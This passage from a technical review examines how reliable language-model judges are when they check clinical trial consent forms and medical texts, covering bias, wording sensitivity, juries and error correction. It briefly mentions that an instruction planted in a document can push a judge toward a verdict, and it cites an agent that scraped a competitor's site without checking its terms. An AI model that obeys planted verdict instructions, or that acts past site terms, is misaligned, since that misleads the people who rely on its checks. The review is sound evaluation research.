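The annotators' scores for 100 trials are the best evidence that this kind of bias didn't produce InformGen's lead, because they rank the two systems in the same order as GPT-4o's scores. However, the annotators applied the same rules, so their scores don't show that InformGen's drafts are better on requirements outside the list.

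The test of key facts is less independent than it looks. Its answers come from human-written forms, but the team used a consent template to decide which kinds of fact to extract, such as the number of participants and the trial's main locations. InformGen also drafts from a template, so it has instructions to include many of the items that the test covers. It still has to get those facts right, which it can't do by copying the template's wording. A stronger test would also check the drafts against requirements withheld from the generator, such as a state's extra disclosure rules.

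### Comparing two texts side by side

Judges may also favour model-written text, whichever model wrote it. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six open-weight judges on German hospital documents. In one part of the audit, the judges and four clinicians compared 35 pairs of discharge summaries on five criteria. Each pair had one summary written by a human and one by a Qwen model.

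| Preferred summary | Clinicians | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 84.6% | 66.3% |
| Model-written | 7.4% | 33.7% |
| Tie | 8.0% | 0% |

One criterion was whether a summary seemed human-written, so the clinicians' figure probably overstates how much they preferred the human summaries on quality. The gap is still large, and the team had chosen gpt-oss-120b as the judge because it agreed closely with experts.

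The Qwen model that wrote the summaries was also one of the judges, but other judges shifted towards its summaries more often than it did. The team therefore rules out self-recognition as the main cause and suggests that models share a bias towards the surface features of model-written prose. This bias matters little for comparing InformGen with its baseline, since models wrote both sets of drafts, but it would be a serious problem for a sponsor comparing a model's consent forms with those its own staff wrote.

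The audit also measured order effects by showing each pair of summaries twice, with the order swapped the second time. The judges reversed their choice in 17% to 34% of cases. For medgemma-27b-it, a medical model, agreement with the clinicians was 54% when the human summary came first and 30% when it came second. The usual remedy is to run both orders and accept a preference only if the judge makes the same choice both times.

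This kind of order effect can't arise when a judge checks one draft against one rule, because there is no second text. InformGen's win rates over the baseline come from comparing compliance scores, not from asking GPT-4o to pick the better draft. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was also much worse when judges compared two texts than when they checked one text against a rule. Checking each draft separately is therefore safer, even if the aim is to rank two generators.

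### Length

Language models that judge general tasks often prefer longer answers. In the audit, the same gpt-oss-120b judge rated summaries of medical reports as less thorough than experts did, and as more succinct by an average of 1.31 points on a five-point scale. Pakull and colleagues consider this consistent with a preference for length, but they didn't test it by varying the length of the texts.

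Longer sections have more room for the required items, so even an unbiased judge should pass them more often. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher could add a few paragraphs of harmless general text to a form that omits the duration of follow-up. The form would still violate Rule 1h, so a judge that changed its verdict to "met" would be responding to length. This test matters because hardly any of InformGen's 18 rules discourage length. A developer who tuned a generator to the scores of a judge that favors length could end up with the long forms that FDA warns against.

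### How the rule is worded

Rewording a rule without changing its meaning should not change the verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), which studies judges that monitor AI agents, gives an example in which the verdict did change. An agent tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the site's terms of service. A Claude Haiku model judged this unsafe when the policy used "must not" and safe when it used "is prohibited from".

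One striking case doesn't show how common the problem is, but *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) provides rates for a medical task. GPT-5-mini judged whether 200 free-text answers about medical images were correct, using the original instructions, a terse version and a verbose version. It also repeated the task with the original instructions.

| Instructions | Verdicts that changed | Agreement with the annotator |
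|---|---|---|
| Original, first run | – | 96.5% |
| Original, second run | 5.5% | 93.0% |
| Terse version | 4.0% | 94.0% |
| Verbose version | 6.0% | 93.0% |

The judge changed up to 6% of its verdicts when its instructions were reworded, and about as many when it was run again with the same instructions, so the experiment shows no separate effect of wording.

*JudgeSense* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison on a larger scale, with 25 judges and 880 items. Rewording reduced agreement more than repetition did on all four tasks, but the effect was large enough to matter in practice on only two. Agreement fell by 0.181 on the task with a graded scale and by 0.057 on the next most affected task. Wording effects are therefore real but often modest, and reporting them requires a repeat run for comparison.

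The choice of judge had a larger effect than the wording in the study of medical images. With the same answers and instructions, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash gave different verdicts on 10.5% of items. Their errors also went in opposite directions:

| Judge | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 15 |

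One author, who isn't a clinician, assigned the reference labels, so some of these apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. But a team that switched judges from GPT-5-mini to Gemini 3 Flash halfway through a project would see the share of answers marked correct rise from 50.0% to 59.5%, even though the answers hadn't changed.

Adding detail to a rule isn't a reliable fix either. Pakull and colleagues gave their judges the definitions used to train the human raters, and every judge's average error on the five-point rating scale went up. On a task closer to a compliance check, finding clinical errors in letters to cancer patients, the definitions raised the share of errors caught by 7 to 10 percentage points for four of the six judges but lowered it by about 10 points for medgemma-27b-it. The judge that caught the most errors with the definitions, 90%, also raised many false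 flags. A sponsor that wants to add FDA's explanations to its rules should therefore measure the effect on its own judge.

A fair test of wording for FDA's rules also has to leave "must" and "should" in place, because a judge that responds when one is swapped for the other is responding correctly.

### Surface cues in place of the rule

A judge could ignore small changes in wording because it understands the rule, or because it pays little attention to the rule at all. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with rules from HealthBench by reversing either the answer or the rule:

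| What they reversed | Verdicts that reversed too |
|---|---|
| The answer, from meeting the rule to breaking it | 37.7% |
| The rule, applied to answers by Gemma | 16.8% |
| The rule, applied to answers by Llama | 32.2% |

A perfect judge would score close to 100% in each row. This judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Another small model wrote the reversed answers and rules, so some reversals may have been faulty. Current models do far better on a similar test, the paired answers used in MedGuard.

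The team also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the rules alone, and it did better than chance. This is weaker evidence of bias, because some rules are harder to meet than others. Anyone who knew that drafts nearly always state the trial's purpose and often omit risks could predict many of a perfect judge's verdicts without reading a draft. Reversing the rule avoids this problem. For a consent form, a tester could replace rule 4c with "The form must not state the number of visits" and see whether the verdicts reverse.

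When a judge has a reference answer, it may look for overlap with that answer and neglect everything else. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, turned multiple-choice exam questions into open ones and had models judge the answers against the official key. A senior physician then examined cases in which one medical expert disagreed with the unanimous verdict of seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. These were the most common features among the 71 usable cases, some of which had more than one:

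| Feature of the answer | Cases | Expert accepted | All seven models accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reading of the question that the key didn't anticipate | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Expected content, plus errors in unnecessary additions | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Medical terms that don't exist | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Expected content in less detail than the key | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Misspelt medical terms | 10 | 1 | 9 |

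The models accepted answers that contained the expected words, even when they also made false statements, and rejected sound answers that lacked those words. The counts don't show how often this happens, because the team looked only at disagreements. One expert, whom the team excluded as an outlier, accounts for 28 of the cases. The pattern is the same without them, but only seven cases of an unanticipated reading remain.

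InformGen's test of key facts has the same structure, using facts from a human-written form as the answer key. A draft that gives the right number of visits and then adds a false statement about them could pass. The compliance judge has no answer key, but many of FDA's rules include examples. Rule 1f mentions clinic visits, diaries and dietary restrictions, so a judge might favour a draft that mentions diaries over one that describes this trial's actual demands. Lasik and colleagues suggest telling judges explicitly how to treat errors outside the expected content. Text in the document can also influence the judge, for instance if it contains an instruction to return a particular verdict.

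### Asking the same judge again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same judge can return different verdicts on the same check. When Pakull and colleagues ran their error-detection task three times, the verdicts on an item differed 6.5% to 10.3% of the time, depending on the model. If each verdict had an independent 5% chance of changing between two runs, only about 40% of consent forms would get the same 18 verdicts both times (0.95^18).

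One remedy is to run each check several times and take the majority vote. Glass and Miron (2026) tested repeated runs in *COMPORCA* on 4.2 million examples of chatbot training data. "Compliance" there means doing what the user asked, not following regulations, but the judge still had to decide whether a text met a stated definition. The open-weight model LongCat-2.0 judged every example five times.

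Any two runs agreed on about 98% of the examples, but noncompliance was rare, and for 52% to 60% of the examples that any single run flagged, at least one of the other four disagreed. The researchers then labelled 450 examples by hand without seeing the votes. The counts below for one to four flags are derived from the published percentages and totals.

| Runs that flagged the example | Examples | Noncompliant according to the human label |
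|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 4 (3%) |
| 1 | 38 | 21 (55%) |
| 2 | 38 | 23 (61%) |
| 3 | 37 | 29 (78%) |
| 4 | 37 | 34 (92%) |
| 5 | 150 | 130 (87%) |

When one or two of the five runs flagged an example, the majority vote was "compliant", but it matched the human label only 44.7% of the time with one flag and 39.5% with two, so the minority was right more often. Over all 450 examples, the majority vote agreed with the human labels 82.4% of the time, slightly less than a single run (83.3%). Agreement rose to 92.0% when the researchers kept only the examples on which all five runs agreed, but this removed the hard cases without improving any label.

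Repeated runs are more useful for deciding what a person should review:

| Refer an example if | Noncompliant examples caught (of 241) | Compliant examples referred (of 209) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one run flags it | 237 (98%) | 63 (30%) |
| At least three runs flag it | 193 (80%) | 31 (15%) |
| All five runs flag it | 130 (54%) | 20 (10%) |

For a consent form, where a false pass does far more harm than a false flag, a single flag in five runs should be enough to trigger a review. These rates come from a sample that deliberately included many disputed examples, so they would differ in ordinary use. The four noncompliant examples that no run flagged represent a group that makes up almost 95% of the full dataset. If 3% of that group is noncompliant, it contains more than twice as many noncompliant examples as the group that all five runs correctly flagged. Four cases are too few for a reliable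 estimate, but they show that repeated runs can't replace an audit of passed checks, because a judge that misreads a rule will usually misread it every time.

### Juries of different models

A jury of different models should help more than five runs of one model, because the models may make different mistakes. How much it helps depends on how strongly their errors correlate. With *k* judges and an average correlation *r* between their errors, the jury is worth about this many independent judges:

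effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation among nine judges was 0.39, which made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even a hundred judges would be equivalent to only about 2.5. On 5.1% of the items, all nine judges were wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that a panel of ten was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed doesn't eliminate the shared errors.

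Juries of models have had mixed results. Pombal and colleagues combined five models from different families, which reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. The jury was at least as accurate as the individual judges, and the quality of the judges mattered more than their variety. In the German audit, a jury of three was no better than a single judge. On the questions about medical images, the majority of three judges agreed with the annotator 97.5% of the time, against 96.5% for GPT-5-mini alone. The majority corrected five of GPT-5-mini's verdicts and made three correct ones wrong, which is too small a difference to show that the jury was better.

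Adding a poor judge to a jury can make its verdicts less accurate. Glass and Miron gave their instructions to a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which agreed with the human labels on only 50.7% of the 450 examples and caught 8.7% of the noncompliant ones. It usually counted "the text doesn't contain the answer" as a compliant response, contrary to the researchers' definition. A jury with two such members and one good judge would usually apply the wrong definition.

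The jury that matched physicians on hospital summaries shows that voting can work on narrow questions. A sponsor that uses a jury should choose its members by how many violations each catches, and should treat a split vote as a reason for human review, just as it should when repeated runs disagree. A unanimous pass deserves less confidence than the number of judges suggests. In the Polish exam study, seven models from two developers unanimously accepted answers with invented medical terms, so those answers would not have reached a physician under any voting rule.

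## Can a judge's measured error rates be relied on for new documents?

Researchers measure a judge's error rates on checks that people have labelled, then use the judge on documents that nobody has labelled. The measured rates may be wrong for the new documents if the labelled sample was too small, if researchers used the judge's verdicts to choose which checks to include, or if the new documents differ from the old ones.

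### How many violations are enough?

Suppose a judge catches 17 of the 20 violations in a validation sample. Its measured detection rate is 85%, but a different 20 violations might have given 75% or 95%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The simplest method gives 69% to 101% here, which can't be right at the upper end. The Wilson interval works better for small samples. For a measured rate *p* based on *n* violations, it is:

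[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

| Violations caught | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 64% to 95% |
| 85 of 100 | 77% to 91% |
| 170 of 200 | 79% to 89% |

If 2% of checks involve a violation, a team would need about 10,000 forms to find 200 real violations of a single rule. This is a strong reason to plant violations instead.

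These intervals assume that the judge's errors are independent, but one vague sentence or unusual trial design can mislead it on several rules in the same form. Errors in the data-reuse study clustered in this way. The formula for the effective size of a jury can also be used to adjust the number of violations. If the 20 violations come from five forms, four in each, and errors within a form have a correlation of 0.5, the violations provide only as much information as 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8 independent ones. The interval then runs from about 50% to 97%.

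A team that doesn't know the correlation can use a bootstrap. The team draws whole forms at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates the detection rate. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the rate varies. Five forms are too few for this to work well, so a validation sample needs many forms as well as many checks.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

A judge's flags consist of real violations that it catches and compliant checks that it flags by mistake. If *v* is the true violation rate:

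flag rate = *v* × detection rate + (1 − *v*) × (1 − compliant pass rate)

Solving for *v* gives a correction:

*v* = (flag rate + compliant pass rate − 1) / (detection rate + compliant pass rate − 1)

For a judge with a detection rate of 0.80 and a compliant pass rate of 0.90, the denominator is 0.70.

| Flag rate | Calculation | Corrected violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.70 | 28.6% |
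| 12% | (0.12 − 0.10) / 0.70 | 2.9% |
| 1% | (0.01 − 0.10) / 0.70 | −12.9% |

The last result is impossible, which shows that the old error rates don't fit the new drafts. A judge with those rates would flag about 10% of checks even if every draft were perfect. If it flags only 1% of a large batch, it must be making fewer false flags on the new drafts than it did in the validation sample.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It dates from 1978 and was first used for screening tests. They add a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the flag rate and the judge's error rates. Suppose the rate of 0.80 was measured on 20 violations and the rate of 0.90 on 180 compliant checks, and the judge then makes 16,200 new checks. The interval for the violation rate is 0% to 9% if the judge flags 12% of the new checks,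 and 22% to 40% if it flags 30%.

Running the judge on more drafts would hardly narrow these intervals, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample. When violations are rare, the estimate depends most on the compliant pass rate. If that rate were 0.91 instead of 0.90, a flag rate of 12% would mean 4.2% violations instead of 2.9%. For this judge, Lee and colleagues' rule for allocating labels suggests labelling about five compliant checks for every violation. A team that mainly wants to know the detection rate would do better to label as many violations as it can find.

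The published interval replaces values below 0% with 0%. This is reasonable for reporting a violation rate, but it can hide a clearly negative estimate, so a team should also report the figure before this replacement.

### What InformGen's scores can show

On procedures and risks, GPT-4o's true positive rate was above 80% and its true negative rate above 85%. If these minimums were its exact rates, it would have flagged 15% of compliant checks, or 20% if "positive" means that the rule is met. InformGen's drafts could then have scored no more than about 85%, yet they scored nearly 100% in most cases. GPT-4o must therefore have passed a much larger share of the compliant checks in those drafts than the published minimums. Using the minimums in the correction would give a negative violation rate.

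The scores do support an upper limit on the true violation rate. It can't exceed the flag rate divided by the detection rate, because the flags include every violation the judge catches. For a section that scored 99%, GPT-4o flagged 1% of the checks. If it caught 80% of the violations, at most 1.25% of the checks were violations. If it caught only 20%, the limit would be 5%.

The detection rate on InformGen's own drafts is hard to measure because they contain so few violations. One hundred trials give 1,400 checks on the 14 rules for procedures and risks, and if 1% were violations, there would be 14 to test the judge on. The limit also holds only if GPT-4o detects violations equally well with two answers to choose from as with the three used in validation.

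Wang and colleagues have good evidence that InformGen complies better than the baseline, but weaker evidence that its compliance is close to 100%. GPT-4o flagged about 26% of the baseline's checks on risks. Under the published minimums, and whichever meaning of "positive" is used, the baseline's true violation rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 33%. InformGen scored 99%, so for its true violation rate to reach even 8%, GPT-4o would have had to miss about seven in eight of its violations.

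### When to count people's labels directly

A team that has paid for human labels could also ignore the judge and simply count the violations in a random sample. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a more precise answer from the same number of labels. If the detection rate and the compliant pass rate are equal and the sample is large, the corrected judge wins only in these ranges:

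| Both rates | True violation rates where the corrected judge is more precise |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |
| 0.98 | 2% to 98% |

For a good generator with a 2% violation rate, the judge would need to be right about 98% of the time on both kinds of check. Below that accuracy, a direct count by people estimates the overall rate better, although it doesn't find violations in the drafts they didn't check. In tests on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, none of seven judges beat a direct count, but GPT-4.1-mini did on another set of chatbot answers.

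Prediction-powered inference combines human labels with the judge's verdicts. In its basic form, it takes the judge's flag rate on all the drafts and adds the human rate minus the judge's rate on a labelled random sample. Suppose the judge flags 12% of 16,200 checks. In a random sample of 200 of them, people find violations in 3% and the judge flags 13%. The estimated violation rate is 12% + (3% − 13%) = 2%.

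A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human count and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's two flag rates:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate on all drafts − flag rate in the sample)

The team chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and λ = 0 uses the human count alone. In the example, the best λ is about 0.2, so the estimate is 3% + 0.2 × (12% − 13%) = 2.8%. The best λ is low because this judge adds little information when violations are rare.

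Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample of the new drafts. The 1978 correction can use an older labelled sample, even if its share of violations differs from theirs, provided the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

### Samples chosen by the judge's verdicts

Teams often ask people to review everything the judge flagged but only a few of the checks it passed. This is a sensible way to find violations, but it badly distorts the judge's measured error rates unless the team reweights the results so that each reviewed item counts for all the items it represents.

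*Sino-US-DrugQA* (Fu, Chen and Lu, 2026), a test of drug regulation, shows how large the distortion can be. A language model wrote nearly 12,000 multiple-choice questions about US and Chinese rules. Another model, deepseek-v4-flash, then judged whether each question was sound, for instance whether the marked answer was correct. It flagged 806 questions, couldn't resolve 126 and passed 10,919. Two regulatory experts reviewed all 932 flagged or unresolved questions and a random 500 of those it passed. They found serious errors in 387 of the 932 and 18 of the 500.

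Each of the 500 passed questions stands for about 22 others, so the 18 errors represent about 393 in the whole set. Counting unresolved questions as flagged, the rates are:

| | Reviewed questions only | Reweighted to all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed questions caught | 387 of 405 (96%) | 387 of about 780 (50%) |
| Sound questions passed | about 47% | about 95% |

The judge missed about half of the flawed questions, although without reweighting it looks strict and seems to miss almost nothing. The 95% interval for the error rate among passed questions is 2.3% to 5.6%, so the judge probably detected between about 39% and 61% of flawed questions. These figures also depend on a strict standard, since either of the two experts could reject a question alone, and they agreed on whether to keep a question only 76% of the time.

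Reweighting matters less for the 70 claims about clinical guidelines, which Zhang and colleagues also chose by the judge's verdicts. In their full set, the judge labeled 3,902 claims fully supported, 3,027 partly supported and 120 neither. Weighting the sample to match raises agreement with annotator 1 from 91.4% to 93.9%. The detection rate stays at 100% if "partial" counts as a violation, because annotator 1 found no errors among the 30 sampled claims that the judge labeled fully supported. But zero errors in 30 is compatible with an error rate of up to 11%. At that upper limit, the 3,902 claims would include more than 400 false passes, and the detection rate would be about 86%.

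### A different generator

Reusing a judge's error rates for a new generator saves labelling, but the judge may detect one model's mistakes much less reliably than another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge whether exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, were correct. In biology, the judge's Youden's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, barely better than guessing.

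Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen in biology, and the two were almost equal in mathematics. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |
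| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | −0.9 |

The correction with shared rates made the comparison worse in both subjects, and its 95% intervals excluded the true value. It divides by J, so it magnifies any difference in the judge's error rates between the two generators. Using separate rates for each generator removed the false certainty, but the interval for biology ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right in biology but greatly overstated the lead.

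The same thing could happen with consent forms. Suppose two generators each violate the rules in 3% of checks, and the judge catches 80% of the violations from each. It passes 98% of compliant checks from the first generator but only 90% from the second, perhaps because the second writes less directly. The judge then flags 4.3% of the first generator's checks and 12.1% of the second's. Correcting both with the average compliant pass rate of 94% gives estimated violation rates of −2.2% and 8.2%. The correction widens the gap from about 8 points to more than 10, although the true rates are equal.

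Fiedler proposes measuring J separately for each generator and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a clear warning against using the same error rates for different generators, but the mathematics results show that an interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify doing so. The biology case is extreme, and a judge with a J of 0.9 would magnify differences far less. But a sponsor that switches to a new drafting model should still label some of the new model's drafts before comparing it with the old one.

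### A different kind of trial, country or rule

Most of the cancer trials in InformGen's dataset began in the United States. Wang and colleagues chose cancer partly because cancer trials' consent forms were better formatted and followed regulatory standards more closely. GPT-4o's error rates could differ for a vaccine trial in healthy volunteers, which has other risks and procedures, or for a form written under another country's rules.

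Fu and colleagues' test roughly measures how well current models know two countries' regulations. In July 2026, four models answered the 11,444 questions that remained after screening.

| Model | All questions | One country's rules | Comparing two countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-terra | 86.4% | 88.9% | 82.7% |
| gemini-3.6-flash | 85.9% | 89.4% | 80.4% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 85.3% | 86.9% | 82.5% |
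| qwen-3.5-max | 83.2% | 85.8% | 79.2% |

The prompts contained only the questions and possible answers, so these scores mostly measure recall. A judge that receives the text of a rule has an easier task. Roughly 3% of the questions left after screening are probably flawed, which also affects the scores. Still, the consistent drop on comparisons is a reason not to rely on a judge to infer how a foreign rule differs from FDA's.

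A change of country can also change the correct verdict. *RegDivergence-101* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 101 pairs of requirements from FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The agencies agreed in 42 pairs and conflicted in 38, and in the other 21 only one of them covered the point. For example, FDA recommends 15 years of follow-up for gene therapy, while EMA decides the length case by case. The pairs aren't a random sample of all requirements, but they show that labels made for FDA's rules can't be used to check verdicts under EMA's.

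Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sorted the pairs into these three groups with an average F1 of 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.91). Its lowest F1 was 0.78 (0.61 to 0.91), on pairs where one agency didn't cover the point. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.85, but neither has formal regulatory credentials. One designs software for regulatory documents and the other manages a trial-management product. Published expert comparisons supplied 59 of the pairs, which makes the labels more credible. Wu and colleagues describe the benchmark as a pilot and warn against using it to decide whether to buy or deploy a system.

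Old labels can also go out of date when a country changes its own rules, as FDA did for decision support software.

### A different judge

OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-4o, so a sponsor setting up a judge now would probably choose a different model. InformGen's published error rates don't apply to that judge. Newer models did well on MedGuard's paired answers, which suggests they would also do better on consent forms, but a sponsor would need to measure this.

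Scores can change considerably when one capable judge replaces another. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge the same claims, written by 14 generators. Replacing deepseek-v4-flash with gpt-5-mini changed the share of fully supported claims by at most 6 points for any generator. Replacing it with grok-4.3 lowered the share for every generator, by 5 to 20 points, and changed the ranking of some generators. The human annotations covered only a sample judged by deepseek-v4-flash, so they don't show whether Grok was too strict or the other two too lenient across the full set.

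Testing a new judge takes much less work than testing a new generator, because the team can run the judge on texts that people have already labelled. Wang and colleagues could use their annotations of 100 trials to test any current model as a judge.

A judge can also change without the sponsor choosing a new one. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, note that companies often update their models without announcing it. They recommend fixing the model version where possible and regularly rerunning a set of cases with known answers, and suggest an alert if performance moves more than 5% from its starting level. That may be too sensitive for a small set, since GPT-5-mini's agreement with the annotator in the study of medical images differed by 3.5 points between identical runs. A sponsor should therefore measure the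 normal variation between identical runs before setting a threshold.

### What a validation report should contain

The MedJUDGE review covers 49 healthcare studies published between 2023 and 2026, and many of them left out basic information or tests:

| Missing from the study | Studies (of 49) |
|---|---|
| Any human validation | 13 |
| Any test for bias | 36 |
| The validators' credentials | 6 |
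| A test of whether the judge's performance stayed stable over time | 49 |

About 40% of the studies also didn't publish their prompts. The 36 studies with human validators used a median of three. Li and colleagues consider this too few for deployment and suggest adding experts until one more changes the agreement figure by less than 0.05.

The review's recommendations and Fiedler's checklist, together with the problems described above, suggest that a validation report for a compliance judge should include:

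1. **The exact system.** This means the versions of the judge and generator, the prompts and settings, the dates of the runs, and the full rule set with its date.
2. **The four counts for each rule.** The report should define "positive" and explain how it counted partly met rules.
3. **The sample.** Readers need to know how many forms it contains, how the team chose them, and what weights it used if the judge's verdicts influenced the choice.
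4. **Confidence intervals.** They should allow for several checks coming from the same form.
5. **The annotators.** The report should give their qualifications and their agreement with one another, as a baseline for their agreement with the judge.
6. **Separate error rates for each generator.** A pooled rate can't support a comparison between generators if the judge treats them differently.
7. **Raw and corrected compliance scores.** A negative corrected violation rate should appear as calculated, with an explanation.
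8. **Limits on reuse.** The report should name the trials and rules it covers and the changes that would require new labels or a new run of the judge.

Most of this takes little extra work, because a team that has validated a judge already has the information. The expensive parts are hiring qualified annotators and collecting enough violations to test each rule. A team that can't afford to do this for every rule could start with the rules where a false pass would do the most harm, and have a person check compliance with the rest.
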